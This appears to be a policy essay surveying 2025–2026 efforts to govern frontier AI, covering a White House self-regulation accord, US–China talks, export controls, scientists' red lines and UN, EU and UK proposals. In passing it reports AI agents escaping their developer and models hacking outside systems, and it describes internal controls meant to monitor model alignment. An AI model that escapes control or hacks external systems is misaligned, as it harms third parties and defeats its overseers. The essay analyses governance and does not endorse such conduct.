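Some local governments have already restricted data centres over everyday local concerns. In August 2025, the city of St. Charles, Missouri, stopped considering proposals for new data centres for a year after residents objected to a project near the city's drinking-water wells. Such rules are legally binding, but only within one city or county, so developers can build elsewhere.

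A national moratorium on new data centres would slow AI gradually, because companies could keep using their existing data centres and improving their algorithms. It would do more to prevent a compute overhang than a ban only on training would. Tom Davidson also wants to stop new data centres first, but as part of an agreement between the United States and China. If only the United States stopped, companies could build abroad and China could catch up in chips.

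### What the states have asked for

A California law already requires the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and a similar New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Neither law limits how fast companies can develop AI. Fortune reports that in September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom ordered officials to speed up a California law that calls for independent oversight of AI companies.

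On 3 September the lead sponsors of safety laws in New York, Illinois and California issued *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026). They called on all frontier laboratories to immediately set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework". The laboratories would negotiate it together, and outsiders would verify compliance. It would last until progress on safety had "demonstrably surpassed" the race for capability. The five legislators expected AI to advance faster than governments could act, but they did not want the framework to replace laws or treaties.

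This was only a request, and it put the companies in an awkward position because jointly negotiating a limit on the speed of development is risky under antitrust law. A state can sometimes protect companies from federal antitrust law by adopting a clear policy and supervising what they do, but a letter from five legislators does neither. The legislators also asked for more at the outset than Amodei did when he published his own plan for pacing nine days later. His first step was only to admit outside evaluators.

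### The White House accord

President Trump chose self-regulation. On 29 September he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that companies should set up:

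1. Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, and keep it from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company acts.

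The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves.

The fourth layer addresses a real weakness. On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems, as Basu (2026) notes in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. A board committee that heard such warnings directly might have acted on them. But the companies choose their own directors and auditors, and no outsider can order them to stop. The main terms include no slowdown and no limits on chips, though the largest seller of AI chips was in the room.

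The people involved disagreed about how much the accord had achieved. Amodei called it "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. According to the text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. If Congress did so, the third layer could become the basis for independent inspections, but the government would still need a separate power to block a dangerous training run.

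Trump had explained at the United Nations a week earlier why he did not want to hold back. "Whoever wins superintelligence wins", he said, adding that the United States was well ahead of China and would stay there. His argument puts winning above almost any shared benefit and leaves out the possibility that the winner loses control of what it has built.

### Washington and Beijing

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 but reached no agreement. That November, in Lima, President Biden and President Xi Jinping affirmed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments published the understanding. It set a useful precedent, but it included no way to check compliance, and it was easy to accept because neither leader wanted a machine to start a nuclear war.

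Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026 and in Washington in September. After the September meeting, the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Such a channel could have helped in July, when OpenAI's agents escaped. If the agents had attacked a Chinese hospital or power company, the Chinese government might have mistaken the accident for an American attack. The channel does not limit what either country builds.

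American politicians had asked for more. Roll Call reports that Sanders urged Trump to seek a ban on superintelligence. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wanted an agreement on "basic inspections and safety standards", a more modest first step.

The leaders met again in Shenzhen in November, and their governments described the result differently. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement released afterwards included that agreement.

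If a promise is unwritten, neither side can hold the other to specific wording, even if the promise is sincere. "Human control" is also vague enough for both governments to support while they race. An American official might think it means that a person approves each military strike, and a Chinese official might think it means that the state can switch off any company's model, but neither meaning would rule out training a stronger model.

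### What China says about slowing down

Chinese official documents support control and international rules, but the main ones do not propose a pause. The Global AI Governance Initiative, which China published in October 2023, asks countries to keep AI under human control. It also opposes "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply of AI technology, a clear reference to American export controls. A safety framework that Chinese standards officials updated in September 2025 lists loss of human control among the dangers.

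The same government wants AI adopted widely and quickly. In August 2025, China's State Council published its "AI Plus" plan, which aims for 70% adoption of new AI devices and agents by 2027 and 90% by 2030. At Davos in January 2025, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang presented safety as a condition for moving faster, comparing AI to a car whose driver cannot accelerate with confidence unless the brakes work.

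These documents do not treat AI as harmless, so the common claim by American officials that China would never discuss the danger is too pessimistic. The documents also do not support another common American claim, that China is waiting for an American offer to stop. China might also see a pause as an attempt to keep it behind the United States, particularly if the export controls continued.

### Export controls

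Since October 2022 the United States has required licences to sell the most advanced AI chips, and the equipment for making them, to China. The rules bind American companies and many foreign ones that use American technology, and violators can go to prison. These rules are the strongest legal restraint any government has placed on access to frontier computing power, but the US government designed them to slow China and keep the American lead.

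The policy has shifted. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers, with the US government taking a quarter of the revenue. Members of both parties have tried to tighten the rules. A bipartisan Senate bill on exports of AI technology to "high-risk actors" went to the banking committee in April 2026 (LegiScan, *AI OVERWATCH Act*, 2026).

Controls on chips could make a later agreement easier or harder. In Gan's model, a pause can hold for a while if the follower has less computing power than the leader, but cannot hold at all if they have equal computing power and monitoring costs what he assumes. By that reasoning, keeping China short of chips allows time to negotiate. The United States could also offer to relax the controls in return for inspections.

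However, the controls reward smuggling, and smugglers avoid leaving records, so inspectors would later have to find those chips without sales documents. The controls also give China a strong reason to build its own chip industry, whose factories American officials could not monitor without China's consent. Amodei wants strict controls and eventually a global agreement, so he has to hope that the pressure will get China to negotiate before it makes the country self-sufficient in chips.

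### Scientists who meet without their governments

Chinese and Western scientists have agreed on more than their governments have. In March 2024 a group including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao met in Beijing as part of the International Dialogues on AI Safety. They proposed "red lines" that no AI system should cross. One was that no system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. Others covered deception, seeking power, serious cyberattacks and assistance with weapons of mass destruction.

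At a meeting in Venice that September, the group asked governments to prepare for AI emergencies. In Shanghai in July 2025, it asked them to set red lines that inspectors could verify. These statements are not binding on anyone, including the scientists' employers. But they show that experts from both countries can agree on how to describe the danger, which removes one obstacle to a treaty.

A treaty would also have to define "approval" in the red line on self-improvement. People at AI companies approve the work that their models do on new models, so the companies could say that they have not crossed the line. It would slow them down only if approval meant a real review of each step, and reviewers might not keep up with thousands of agents.

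### The United Nations, Europe and Britain

World leaders discussed AI throughout the opening week of the UN General Assembly in September 2026. In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, Aguirre (2026) reports a UN-backed scientific panel's warning that safeguards were "unravelling". On the same day, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control. Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing", and the next day Amodei and Sam Altman asked the Security Council for international cooperation and common standards for testing models.

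Guterres had used the companies' own word, but his speech did not oblige any country to act. Trump rejected what he called a "globalist scheme to control" AI, and the United States could veto binding measures in the Security Council. Aguirre welcomed the speeches but wanted every country to license AI companies, make executives criminally liable for serious harm, halt recursive self-improvement, and shut unsafe companies out of its market.

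The last of these demands does not depend on American consent, and the European Union's AI Act already contains a version of it. Under the Act, developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations must assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission can fine them up to 3% of their worldwide turnover and order them to withdraw a model from the European market. These rules bind American and Chinese companies that sell models in Europe, but they give officials much less power over models that a company keeps for its own research. The danger from automated AI research would begin with those internal models.

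Britain has proposed a broader but softer agreement. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. According to the prime minister's office, Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses.

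The G20 is a sensible place to try, because the United States and China are both members. But its declarations require consensus and have no penalties, so either country could weaken the text or ignore it. Business Quarter reports that Burnham wants international principles before a British AI law, which leaves Britain without binding limits of its own while it asks other countries to accept some. In September, his government had also declined to support Alex Sobel's bill to ban superintelligence.

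### Measured against the draft treaties

MIRI's draft treaty would need registered chips, inspectors, agreed limits on training and research, and penalties. Plan A would need the United States and China to audit each other's data centres. No official measure provides any of this between the two countries. Scher and colleagues at MIRI also described a gradual path to their treaty, which is a fairer standard for judging governments that have only just started talking.

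| Step on the gradual path | What the United States and China had announced by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| A joint declaration on the danger | Similar words about human control, in separate accounts |
| A promise not to be first to use AI for cyberattacks on vital systems | Nothing |
| Secure lines of communication | A dialogue and an incident channel |
| Confidential information about their most consequential AI systems | Nothing |
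| Advance notice of large training runs | Nothing |
| Agreed limits, with tested ways to check them | Nothing |

The incident channel is the clearest progress. The two governments could start using it to notify each other of large training runs without agreeing to limit them, and each could check the other's notices against its own satellite images and spies' reports. A record of honest notices would give both sides some evidence about whether a stricter agreement could work.

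The United States would first have to get the information from its own companies. President Biden's October 2023 order required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, but Trump revoked it in January 2025, and the White House accord did not restore the requirement.
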